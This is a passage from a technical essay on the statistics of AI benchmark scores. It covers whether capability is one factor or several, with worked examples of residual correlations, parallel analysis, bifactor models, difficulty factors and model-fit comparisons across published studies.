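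Krakauer's parallel analysis did not retain a second component, but this is not evidence against groups among the benchmarks. The second component's eigenvalue was 0.35, and it had to exceed the threshold of 1.48 from random data. The five eigenvalues must add up to 5 and the first was 4.5, so the second could not have exceeded 0.5.

A more serious objection is that the two groups also differ in difficulty. Krakauer himself describes MATH and GPQA as testing reasoning at the difficulty frontier, whereas models reached high scores on GSM8K and HumanEval sooner. With S-shaped curves, that alone can create the pattern. Suppose that three models differ only in general capability, and that their scores contain no noise:

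| Model | Each of two easy benchmarks | Each of two hard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 18% | 1% |
| Middling | 82% | 18% |
| Strong | 99% | 82% |

Standardising the scores and subtracting each model's average leaves the middling model with residuals of +0.45 standard deviations on the easy benchmarks and −0.45 on the hard ones. The other two models each have residuals of −0.22 on the easy benchmarks and +0.22 on the hard ones. The residuals therefore correlate at +1 within each pair of benchmarks and at −1 between the pairs, even though there is only one capability. Psychometricians call this spurious second dimension a difficulty factor. Subtracting a straight-line trend over time does not remove it.

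The residuals show that a linear one-factor model misses a contrast between GSM8K and HumanEval on one side and MATH and GPQA on the other. We can't tell from these data whether the contrast reflects two kinds of skill or two levels of difficulty. It is small, with the second component accounting for about 7% of the total variance, and it may not be stable. Krakauer reports that the partial correlation between MATH and GPQA fell from 0.92 in the first period to 0.13 in the second, but each period has only seven models, so chance alone could produce values from about −0.84 to 0.62.

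### Prediction errors in the ECI

Ho and colleagues examined the prediction errors of the formula behind the ECI. The formula allows for S-shaped curves, so it should be less prone to difficulty factors. They measured its accuracy with R², the share of the variance in a benchmark's scores that the predictions account for. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

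These figures somewhat overstate the formula's accuracy, because its parameters were fitted to the same scores it was predicting, with only about five scores per parameter. A wide range of capability in the sample also raises R², just as it raises correlations. R² can't be used to tell noise from a second skill, since both add to the errors.

On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, in which models work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for coding and less for tasks involving images, and that Google DeepMind does the reverse.

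A hypothetical example shows why correlated prediction errors count against a single dimension. Suppose that half the models come from a developer that specialises in coding and half from one that specialises in images. The first developer's models score 5 points above prediction on coding benchmarks and 5 below on image benchmarks, while the second's do the opposite. Each score also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. The developer effect and the noise each contribute a variance of 25, so the errors on two coding benchmarks correlate at 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5, and those on a coding and an image benchmark at −0.5. If all the error were noise with a variance of 50, R² would be the same but the errors on different benchmarks would be uncorrelated. A model's error on one coding benchmark would then not help predict its score on another. With specialised developers it would help,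 and a second number for each model would improve the predictions.

The pattern in the ECI is only suggestive. Ho and colleagues chose the two benchmarks as examples of poor prediction, and among 38 benchmarks a few will show striking errors by chance. The errors of related models are also not independent. If the software used to run SWE-bench Verified suited Claude models, they would all score higher than predicted on that benchmark without being better at coding in general.

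Third, the surplus on one benchmark partly causes the shortfall on the other. Least squares sets each model's estimated capability where its errors roughly cancel, with more weight on the benchmarks that best separate models at that level. A very good result on SWE-bench Verified raises a Claude model's estimated capability, which raises its predicted score on GeoBench. The model could then fall short of that prediction even if it is no worse at reading images than other models of similar overall capability.

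The case would be stronger if the same pattern appeared on more coding and image benchmarks. The "Claudiness" component that Epoch AI found in nearly the same data is some sign that it does.

### A sound procedure

No fixed threshold suits every dataset, because the expected residuals depend on the number of benchmarks, the number of models and the noise in each benchmark. Christensen and colleagues recommend simulating the residuals that one factor would produce in the dataset being tested. In their example, teachers rated hyperactivity in 566 Danish schoolchildren on nine questions. The highest Q3 was 0.34, between "Blurts out answers" and "Difficulty awaiting turn". They generated 10,000 artificial datasets from the fitted one-factor model and recorded the highest Q3 in each. Only 1% of these values were above 0.24, so one factor was very unlikely to explain the link between the two questions.

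For AI benchmarks, the procedure would go as follows:

1. Fit a common factor or an IRT model and calculate the residuals from that. Residuals from the first principal component have the negative bias built in.
2. Simulate several thousand score matrices from the fitted model, with the same number of models, the same empty cells and the same noise on each benchmark. The simulation should use S-shaped curves, so that any difficulty factor appears in the baseline too.
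3. Refit the one-factor model to each simulated matrix, and record the SRMR, the average residual correlation and the highest one.
4. Compare the real data with these results. The most useful statistic is the gap between the highest residual correlation and the average, which in the simulations by Christensen and colleagues depended less on the number of questions than the highest value alone.
5. Check any apparent group on benchmarks and models that played no part in suggesting it, and repeat the analysis without each developer in turn.

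The threshold can be much lower for a pair of benchmarks that the analyst names in advance. In the Danish data, a Q3 of about 0.06 would have been significant at the 5% level for one such pair, compared with 0.19 for the highest of all 36 pairs.

Small samples need a much higher threshold for residual correlations. Christensen and colleagues found that a Q3 more than 0.2 above the average usually indicates a real link, but they simulated samples of 200 to 1,000 people. With only 19 models, a rough calculation suggests that the highest of ten partial correlations would need to be about 0.6 above the average to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation between MATH and GPQA in Krakauer's data is 0.83 above the average, which exceeds this threshold, but the calculation assumes independent models and straight-line relationships. A simulation with S-shaped curves would be a fairer test.

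Even the sign of a correlation between two benchmarks can depend on which models are in the sample. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) compared scores on MATH and MuSR, a set of reasoning problems built around short stories. The correlation was about 0.50 across 4,576 open models but −0.64 in a curated subset of 188, a reversal they attribute to differences in model size. In the subset, no weighted average of the two benchmarks with positive weights could correlate above 0.42 with both, so a single number would describe those models badly, though it works tolerably for the full set.

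## Whether there is a second factor, and how large it is

Correlated residuals show that one factor misses some of what the test scores have in common, but not how much. To measure the rest, analysts add a second factor to the equation and compare its loadings with those of the first.

### A second factor in the worked example

Benchmarks 3 and 4 of the worked example both test coding, and they correlate at 0.62, which is 0.20 more than the general factor implies. Suppose that a coding factor S supplies the difference, with a loading of 0.447 on each. With G for the general factor, the equation for benchmark 3 becomes

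z₃ = 0.7G + 0.447S + e₃

If G and S are uncorrelated, their contributions to a correlation add up, so the correlation here is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.447 × 0.447 = 0.42 + 0.20 = 0.62.

Psychometricians call this a bifactor model. Every benchmark loads on the general factor, and some also load on a narrower group factor that is uncorrelated with it. S is therefore not coding skill as a whole. It is how much better or worse a model codes than its general ability would suggest. *AI Cartography* (2026), which sets out a version with one group factor per benchmark, considers uncorrelated factors unrealistic for human abilities and describes the structure as untested for AI models. The assumption is convenient all the same, because it splits the variance of each benchmark into separate parts:

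| | General factor | Coding factor | Specific to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark 2 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Benchmark 3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Benchmark 4 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Total | 2.30 | 0.40 | 1.30 |

The coding factor accounts for 0.40 ÷ 4 = 10% of the total variance and 0.40 ÷ 2.70 = 15% of the common variance. The general factor accounts for the other 85% of the common variance, a share called its explained common variance.

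Omega hierarchical measures something slightly different: how much of the variance in a total score comes from the general factor. It is

omega hierarchical = (sum of the general loadings)² ÷ variance of the total score

The general loadings add up to 3.0. The variance of the sum of the four standardised scores is 4 plus twice the sum of the six correlations, or 11.1. Omega hierarchical, the general factor's share of that variance, is therefore 3.0² ÷ 11.1 = 0.81. Of the remaining 19%, 7 points come from the coding factor and 12 from the parts specific to single benchmarks. Omega hierarchical matters to someone who ranks models by their average score. It tends to rise as benchmarks are added, because the specific parts average out, so a high value is compatible with a real second factor.

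The size of the coding factor is estimated from one number, the 0.20 by which benchmarks 3 and 4 correlate more than expected. This determines only the product of the two coding loadings. Loadings of 0.25 and 0.80 would also give 0.20, but the coding factor would then account for 23% of the common variance instead of 15%. Analysts with only two benchmarks in a group have to make an assumption about the loadings, usually that they are equal, which gives the smallest possible factor. Omega hierarchical is 0.81 with either pair of loadings.

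The correlations alone don't determine which pair of benchmarks shares a group factor. A model with general loadings of 0.74, 0.66, 0.85 and 0.73 and a group factor joining benchmarks 1 and 2, instead of 3 and 4, reproduces all six correlations just as well. The analyst has to know from other evidence that benchmarks 3 and 4 are the related pair. With three or more coding benchmarks, the correlations among them would determine a separate group-factor loading for each.

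### Parallel analysis, step by step

The example assumed a second factor. With real scores, the analyst first has to decide whether there is one, usually by looking at eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the variance of one principal component. Each component after the first is the weighted sum of scores with the most variance among those uncorrelated with all earlier components. For p benchmarks there are p eigenvalues, which add up to p, so their average is 1.

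The oldest rule, Kaiser's, keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. But chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 even when the benchmarks have nothing in common. Parallel analysis corrects for this:

1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real correlation table and put them in order of size.
2. Generate random, unrelated scores for the same number of models and benchmarks, and calculate the eigenvalues of those.
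3. Repeat the second step many times, and note the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalue, of the second largest, and so on.
4. Compare each real eigenvalue with its random counterpart, starting with the largest, and stop at the first that falls short. The factors before it are the ones to keep.

In Zhu's data on 96 configurations and 12 benchmarks, the largest eigenvalue was 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor. *CogBattery* (2026), which tested 54 models on cognitive tasks and compared their results with people's, found a second eigenvalue of 2.22, above its threshold of 1.82, and kept two factors. The second factor survived when each of the 23 model families counted only once, but it disappeared when the analysis used just the 12 key measures.

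Parallel analysis can miss a real second factor when the first is dominant, which matters a great deal for AI benchmarks. It keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds a threshold, the corresponding eigenvalue from random data. The four eigenvalues in the worked example are 2.78, 0.59, 0.36 and 0.27. The random eigenvalues all approach 1 as the number of models grows, so parallel analysis would miss the coding factor, at 0.59, however many models the analyst tested. As in Krakauer's data, the dominant first factor leaves too little of the eigenvalues' fixed total for the second to exceed the threshold.

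More benchmarks help, but it can take a lot of them. Suppose that there are two categories with m benchmarks each, which correlate at 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across, the medians that Epoch AI found. The second eigenvalue is then

1 + (m − 1) × 0.79 − m × 0.68

With six benchmarks in each category, this comes to 0.87, close to the 0.91 in Zhu's data. It exceeds 1 only when each category has at least eight benchmarks. Yet the category factors account for 14% of the common variance, so Zhu's result doesn't rule out group factors as large as the one in the worked example.

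A fairer comparison would use random data that already contain one strong factor, as in the simulations recommended for residual correlations. If all twelve of Zhu's benchmarks depended equally on a single factor, the other eleven eigenvalues would average 0.22, and by a rough calculation the largest of them would be about 0.4. The observed 0.91 is more than twice that. A group factor could explain the excess, but so could one benchmark that is much noisier than the rest. (A test based on predicting held-out scores, which Zhu ran on the same data, also pointed to more than one dimension.)

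In Kearns's data on 4,395 models, parallel analysis kept five factors among the 19 puzzle subtasks, and six after Kearns removed the effect of model size. With that many models, random eigenvalues barely exceed 1, so the threshold for keeping a factor is only just above 1. The adjustment lowered the largest eigenvalue by 2.36, and because the eigenvalues have a fixed total, the others must have gained 2.36 between them. An additional factor after such an adjustment may therefore be an old one that cleared the threshold only because the first shrank.

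### How saturation creates a false second factor

A second factor that passes the test may still be a difficulty factor and not a second skill.

Suppose that three models differ in a single ability, with values of −2, 0 and 2. Their scores follow S-shaped curves with a slope of 1, on an easy benchmark with difficulty −2 and a hard one with difficulty 2:

| Ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Log-odds, easy | Log-odds, hard |
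|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 | −4 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 4 | 0 |

No single linear factor fits both benchmarks, because the middle model's score is about four-fifths of the way from the weakest model's to the strongest's on the easy benchmark but only one-fifth of the way on the hard one.

The two benchmarks correlate at 0.80, even though a single ability completely determines the scores on both. With two easy and two hard benchmarks of this kind, the second component would account for 10% of the total variance. The real coding factor in the worked example accounts for the same share, so the size of a second component isn't enough to tell whether it reflects a second ability.

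The last two columns of the table show the standard repair. A logit transform replaces each score with its log-odds, which turns the curves into straight lines. The benchmarks then correlate at exactly 1 and the second factor vanishes. With real scores the repair is only partial, for several reasons:

- A score of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so the analyst has to replace it with something like 0.5% or 99.5%, and the choice affects the correlations.
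- The transform magnifies noise near the ends. On a benchmark with 100 questions, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.20 for a model that scores 50% and 0.71 for one that scores 98%.
- On four-option multiple-choice questions the curve flattens at 25%, because weak models can guess. Ordinary log-odds don't straighten that bend. Subtracting the guessing rate first can help, but it fails for models that score below chance.
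- Once the top models all score near the maximum, the remaining differences between them are mostly noise, and no transform can recover the information.

Rank correlations also remove the false factor in this example, since both benchmarks put the models in the same order. But they have the last problem too, because the order of models nearly tied at the top is close to random.

In Zhu's data, a logit transform of the percentage-scored benchmarks raised the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 91.8%. The share left for the other two factors fell from 25.5% to 8.2%, so about two-thirds of the apparent extra structure depended on the scale of the scores. (The released notebook doesn't contain the calculation behind the 91.8%.)

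The loadings suggest that some of that structure came from how hard the benchmarks are. After adjusting for release date, but without the transform, Zhu labelled the third factor "physics and hard-reasoning". It consists almost entirely of CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, which has a loading of 0.99. Humanity's Last Exam is next at 0.49, followed by a test of banking workflows at 0.38. Zhu also found that scores on these three benchmarks were the most heavily bunched near the bottom. Physics and bank customer service have little in common except that most models do badly on both tests, so this factor looks more like difficulty than a skill.

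### "Claudiness" in the data behind the ECI

The best-known candidate for a second factor in AI capability comes from Epoch AI's principal component analysis of the scores behind the ECI. Epoch AI left out older benchmarks and models with few scores, and kept only the best score when a model was tested at several reasoning settings. It applied a logit transform to percentage scores, then estimated each missing score as an average over the five most similar models, giving closer models more weight.

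The first component, with about half the variance, had weights that were all positive and fairly even: 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In a parallel analysis the second component was borderline, and the rest were no larger than noise. These are the main weights in the second:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
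|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer desktop | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer desktop | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

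A model scores high on this component if, compared with other models, it is better at agentic tasks (those done over many steps, using software) than at vision and hard mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest scorers were all Claude models, from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI: GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of GPT-4o. Epoch AI acknowledges that the component isn't very significant statistically, but finds it plausible because Anthropic is known to have focused on agentic coding.

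The estimated scores are the most obvious weakness. Suppose that only one Claude model and one GPT model have been run on two computer-use benchmarks, and that the Claude model scored higher on both. The procedure would fill every other cell in the two columns with a weighted average of those two models' scores. Each model's weights would be the same in both columns, because they depend only on its similarity to the two tested models. The two benchmarks would then correlate perfectly across all the models, even though only two were tested. If Claude models resemble each other on other benchmarks, they would also get the higher estimates. A component that separates Claude models from GPT models could therefore arise from very few real scores.

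Real cases are less extreme, but the same mechanism can inflate correlations wherever scores are sparse. Ordinary parallel analysis doesn't allow for this, since its random tables have no empty cells to fill. Six of the seven benchmarks in the table above are not among the twelve that make up 80% of the first component's weight. This could be because they test something different or because few models have real scores on them. Simulating one-factor data with the same empty cells, and filling them by the same method, would show how often a second component of this size appears by chance.

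The mix of developers is another problem, because five Claude models are not five independent pieces of evidence. If each developer's models all had the same strengths and weaknesses, the effective sample size would be the number of developers. With 12 benchmarks, going from 96 independent models to 20 would raise the parallel-analysis threshold for the largest eigenvalue from 1.79 to roughly 3, so a component with an eigenvalue near 1.79 would fall well below the threshold. *CogBattery* ran a check that averaged the models in each family first, and the same check would make sense here. It would also help to drop all the Claude models and see whether agentic tasks still separate from vision and mathematics. If they don't, the component reflects one company's products and is little evidence of how the skills relate in general.

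Saturation is a less convincing explanation. A difficulty factor tends to put the weakest and strongest models at one end and the middling ones at the other. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 being at the same end would fit that pattern. But the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, released between the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is at the opposite end from both of them.

Zhu's data offer some independent support, because they contain no estimated scores. When Zhu extracted three factors and adjusted for release date, a terminal-based agentic benchmark loaded at 1.01 on the first factor and GDPval, a set of tasks from paid professional work, at 0.84. GPQA Diamond loaded on the second factor and CritPt on the third, and both had loadings near zero on the first. This pattern resembles the contrast between agentic tasks and hard academic problems in Epoch AI's second component. But parallel analysis had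 kept only one factor, the first factor correlated at 0.67 with the third, and the loading of another agentic benchmark could have been anywhere from 0.10 to 0.78. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises made-up answers, also loaded on the "agentic" factor, at 0.69. Together the two analyses make a modest agentic factor likely, but neither gives a reliable estimate of its size.

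### Earlier studies that found more factors

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a Stanford test suite. Both the models and the tasks now look very basic. Using the Hull method, which weighs a solution's fit against its number of factors, they found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and core language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The three explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the total variance, and correlated with each other at between 0.22 and 0.51.

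Instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, plausibly explains the language-modelling factor. It correlated at −0.50 with that factor and at +0.44 with reasoning. Such training moves a model away from its original task of predicting text, so the two abilities could diverge.

However, a few models dominate the results. One small InstructGPT model scored 4.0 standard deviations below average on the language modelling factor and accounts for 56% of the variation in the 29 models' scores on it. Two large InstructGPT models scored 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above average on the reasoning factor and together account for 78% of the variation in those scores, so this factor largely separates two models from the other 27. Burnell and colleagues found much the same factors with a Bayesian method, which they considered more robust to small samples, but it used the same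 29 models, including the outliers. They caution that the sample was small and the fit somewhat poor.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, by Ilić and Gignac, had a far larger sample: 591 models, left after the removal of near-duplicates from 3,862 on the Hugging Face website. They expected a general factor with four group factors below it, borrowed from a theory of human intelligence: reasoning, knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. That model gave negative variances for two of the factors, which is impossible. Parallel analysis then suggested a single factor, but even adding a second did not cure the one-factor model's poor fit. (Ilić and Gignac note that parallel analysis gets the number wrong in about a quarter of cases.)

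They settled on a bifactor model. Its general factor accounts for 65.6% of the total variance and has an omega hierarchical of 0.94, above the mid to high 0.80s typical of human tests. Knowledge and reading/writing merged into one group factor with an average loading of 0.50. If that factor covers all six knowledge and reading/writing tests, it accounts for at least 12.5% of the total variance and about 16% of the common variance, very close to the shares for the coding factor in the worked example. The model also needed three extra links between pairs of tests, each in effect another small factor shared by two tests. One of these links was between European and US history, which correlated at 0.97.

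The group factor may partly reflect how difficult the tests are. Average scores on its six tests ranged from 50% to 74%. Of the other six tests, the five that involve mathematics averaged between 18% and 43%, and many models were probably guessing on most of the multiple-choice ones. The exception is HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, which averaged 72%. Ilić and Gignac analysed the raw percentages, so a difference between easier and harder tests could have appeared in their factor model as a knowledge and reading factor.

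*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most factors, eight, from 60 models tested on 44 tasks with no missing scores. The researchers gave the factors names such as long-document comprehension, domain knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. The factors were stable, each turning by less than 14 degrees when the researchers removed 30% of the models at random and repeated the analysis. But factors that reflected only task difficulty would be stable too, and Maimon and colleagues themselves report that "task difficulty overrides domain", with easy, saturated tasks gathering on the first factor and harder ones forming factors of their own. The factor for truthful instruction-following again depends heavily on one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose score is 5.2 standard deviations above average and accounts for nearly half of the variation across the 60 models.

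### Why the counts differ

| Study | Data | Rule | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Hull method | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Parallel analysis | 1, then a group factor added |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 subtasks | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 |
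| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | 65 models, 163 tasks | Parallel analysis | Up to 3 |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 |

Much of the difference comes from the rule used to choose the number of factors. Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, is very lenient when there are few models per task. By a rough calculation, purely random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks would have about 18 eigenvalues above 1, and the eighth largest would be about 1.9. Maimon and colleagues limited the number of factors by also aiming for 85% of the variance, but that threshold is a convention, not a comparison with chance. Parallel analysis tends to keep too few factors when the first is dominant, as it was in Zhu's data.

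Whether a second factor appears, and how large it is, also depends on how many benchmarks test each skill, because ten benchmarks of one skill add far more to an eigenvalue than two do. A set of 44 tasks that includes about eight on reading and summarising documents can easily yield a document factor. In a set of ten or twelve broad benchmarks, most skills appear only once or twice and end up in the residuals.

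Researchers also describe the same structure in different ways. In the earlier example, two coding and two maths benchmarks correlate at 0.8 within each subject and 0.3 across subjects. These correlations can be described by a general factor with a loading of 0.74 on all four benchmarks, plus a second factor with loadings of +0.5 on coding and −0.5 on maths. The general factor accounts for 69% of the common variance. But an analyst can rotate the factors, which means replacing them with weighted combinations that reproduce exactly the same correlations. A rotation of 45 degrees gives a coding factor, with loadings of 0.88 on the coding benchmarks and 0.17 on the maths ones, and a maths factor with the reverse. This description has no general factor, and each of its two factors accounts for 50% of the common variance.

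Maimon and colleagues used a rotation of this kind, varimax, which keeps the factors uncorrelated and favours loadings that are either high or near zero. Varimax spreads any general factor across the other factors, so their eight skills are not evidence against a general factor. Burnell and colleagues let their factors correlate, and a general factor would appear in those correlations, which reach 0.51. Ilić and Gignac included a general factor in their model from the start. To compare such studies, an analyst would have to refit them all in the same form, for example as bifactor models, and compare the shares of common variance instead of the number of factors.

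## Fitting models with one factor and with several, and comparing them

Analysts can write each candidate structure as a set of equations, fit each one to the same scores, and compare the results, instead of using a rule to decide how many factors there are.

### Why an extra factor always improves the fit

A one-factor model is nested in a two-factor model, meaning that it is the two-factor model with every loading on the second factor set to zero. So the best two-factor solution can't fit the data worse than the best one-factor solution. In practice it fits better even when only one factor exists, because every sample contains some chance correlations that the second factor can fit. A better fit is therefore evidence of a second factor only if the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

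The likelihood-ratio test checks this. The likelihood L is the probability that a fitted model gives to the observed scores, and the test statistic is

2 × (ln L of the larger model − ln L of the smaller model)

If the smaller model is correct, the statistic has an average about equal to the number of extra parameters in the larger model. With one extra parameter, it exceeds 3.84 in 5% of samples.

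In the worked example with four benchmarks, the two coding benchmarks correlate at 0.62 instead of 0.42. The smaller model has one factor. The larger one adds a single parameter for the link between the coding benchmarks and reproduces all six correlations exactly. The likelihood-ratio statistic is then about 0.097 times the number of AI models tested. For the 19 AI models in Krakauer's core sample, it is only 1.8, below the 5% significance threshold of 3.84. The statistic reaches that threshold with about 40 AI models, but it takes about 80 to have a good chance of a significant result despite sampling noise. With Kearns's 4,395 AI models, an excess correlation of just 0.03 would be significant. The test therefore tends to miss real factors in small samples and to reject the one-factor model because of trivial excess correlations in large ones.

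The 3.84 threshold also assumes that the analyst named the coding pair in advance. If the second factor can take any form, the standard thresholds don't strictly apply, and a threshold from simulated one-factor data is again safer.

### Measuring the size of the misfit

Fit indices try to measure how badly a model fits, separately from whether the misfit is significant. They start from χ², the likelihood-ratio statistic for the model against one that reproduces every correlation. The degrees of freedom (df) are the number of constraints that the data could violate, which is two for one factor and four benchmarks. For n AI models, the two most common indices are

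RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) ÷ (df × (n − 1))]

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) ÷ (χ²₀ − df₀)

RMSEA stands for root mean square error of approximation, and CFI for comparative fit index. The zeros in the CFI formula refer to a baseline model in which no two benchmarks correlate. By convention, a model fits well if its RMSEA is at most 0.06 and its CFI is at least 0.95.

With 200 AI models, the one-factor fit in the worked example has a χ² of 19.3, and the baseline has a χ² of 364 with six degrees of freedom. That gives a CFI of 0.95, which passes, and an RMSEA of 0.21, which fails badly. The CFI is high because the benchmarks correlate so strongly that the baseline fits very poorly. RMSEA penalizes misfit heavily in models with few degrees of freedom. Studies of AI benchmarks often combine strong correlations with few degrees of freedom, so reporting only one of the two indices can be very misleading.

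Information criteria instead charge a model for each of its d parameters:

AIC = 2d − 2 ln L

BIC = d × ln n − 2 ln L

Lower AIC and BIC values are better. A second factor on 12 benchmarks adds 11 parameters. With 96 AI models, as in Zhu's data, 2 ln L would have to rise by more than 22 to improve the AIC and by more than 50 to improve the BIC.

A one-factor model sometimes fits poorly by every measure. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 models on eight benchmarks of safety, not capability. One factor explained 47% of the variance, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors raised the CFI to only 0.88, and three raised it to 0.97. One factor fitted poorly mainly because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. As a result, scores on two of the harm benchmarks had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77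 with scores on an over-refusal benchmark. Capability benchmarks seldom show negative correlations like these, so the case against one factor is much harder to establish for capability.

### Predicting scores that the model has not seen

The most convincing way to compare the models is usually to hide some scores, fit each model to the rest, and see which predicts the hidden scores best. A factor that only reflects chance correlations will make these predictions worse.

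Held-out prediction and information criteria can favor different models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compared a simple IRT model, in which questions differ only in difficulty, with richer ones, including a multidimensional version. In three of four question categories, the richer models had a better BIC on the visible cells but predicted the hidden 10% of cells less well.

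The result also depends on which scores the analyst hides. If the data contain the same AI model at three reasoning settings, and the analyst hides one setting's score on a benchmark, the other two settings probably have nearly the same score. A statistical model with many factors can then predict the hidden score well by learning that AI model's quirks. Hiding whole families of AI models is a harder test because it removes these near-duplicates.

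### Why the data can't fix the axes

None of these comparisons can determine what the factors are. Suppose there are two factors, with an AI model's values on them written as a list f and the loadings as a table Λ. The predicted scores are Λf. For any rotation R, with R′ its reverse,

Λf = (ΛR)(R′f)

because rotating and then rotating back changes nothing. The rotated loadings ΛR and the rotated values R′f therefore give the same predictions, the same likelihood and the same fit indices.

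In the earlier case of two coding and two maths benchmarks, a model with values of 1 on the general factor and 0.5 on the coding-versus-maths contrast is predicted to get standardised scores of 0.99 on coding and 0.49 on maths. After the 45-degree rotation, the same model has a coding ability of 1.06 and a maths ability of 0.35, but its predicted scores stay the same, so benchmark scores can't be used to choose between the two descriptions.

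Two factors leave one free rotation angle, four leave six and five leave ten. Exploratory studies choose the angles by a rule, usually one that makes the factors easy to name. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fitted three factors to individual questions from six older benchmarks, and used varimax rotation to get factors for quantitative reasoning, procedural common sense and resistance to misconceptions. The AI models' ranks on these factors were very uncertain. For each factor, the rank intervals of the five top-scoring models all included first place, and many of the intervals covered dozens or hundreds of places.

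Confirmatory factor analysis (CFA) avoids free rotation by fixing some loadings at zero in advance, for example the loadings of mathematics questions on the instruction-following factor. This makes the axes unique, but only because the analyst has assumed some of the loadings instead of estimating them.

### Six structures for the Open LLM Leaderboard

*AI Cartography* used CFA on 4,287 open models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. The data are answers to individual questions from six benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MuSR, the hardest level of MATH, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Fitting all of the roughly 20,000 questions at once was impractical, so the paper drew a small random set of questions from each benchmark, fitted six structures to those questions, and repeated this 400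 times.

The last column of the table gives the AUC on held-out answers, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. All the figures are medians.

| Structure | What it assumes | CFI | RMSEA | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
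| One general factor | A single ability behind every question | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Hierarchical | One ability per benchmark, related only through a general factor | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Correlated factors | One ability per benchmark, related in any way | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor | A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the benchmark factors may correlate | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.58 |

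*AI Cartography* prefers the bifactor model, which had the best held-out AUC and beat the simpler structures in every likelihood-ratio test. Those tests are weak evidence, because with about 3,000 AI models in each fit, even small differences can be statistically significant. No structure came near a CFI of 0.95, although most met the usual cutoff for RMSEA. The two indices together imply that a baseline with no correlations has an RMSEA of only about 0.11, so an RMSEA of 0.05 is less impressive here than it would usually be.

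The held-out results for the two structures with freely correlated factors are odd. Each includes, as a special case, a structure that predicts well, and adds at most 15 parameters to it. Overfitting with so few extra parameters, on thousands of AI models, could hardly reduce the AUC from about 0.9 to nearly 0.5, so a problem in estimating the models' abilities seems more likely. The AUC is also a weak test of the general factor, since the structure with independent factors scored 0.90 without one. A model's answers to other questions from the same benchmark are apparently enough to predict most of its answers.

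*AI Cartography* controlled for the models' flexibility by shuffling questions among the benchmarks, which made the benchmark labels meaningless, and refitting each model. With a slightly different averaging method, the CFI on the original data was 0.760 for one general factor and 0.843 for the bifactor model. With shuffled labels, the bifactor model's CFI was 0.797. So nearly half of its advantage over one factor came from having more parameters, and the rest came from real similarities among questions in the same benchmark.

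This is good evidence that one factor can't explain the answers to individual questions, but one number could still be enough to summarise the six benchmark scores. In the bifactor model, each benchmark's own factor is unrelated to all the other factors, so it only adds variance specific to that benchmark when the questions are summed. The total scores would then correlate only through the general factor, as in a one-factor model of benchmark scores.

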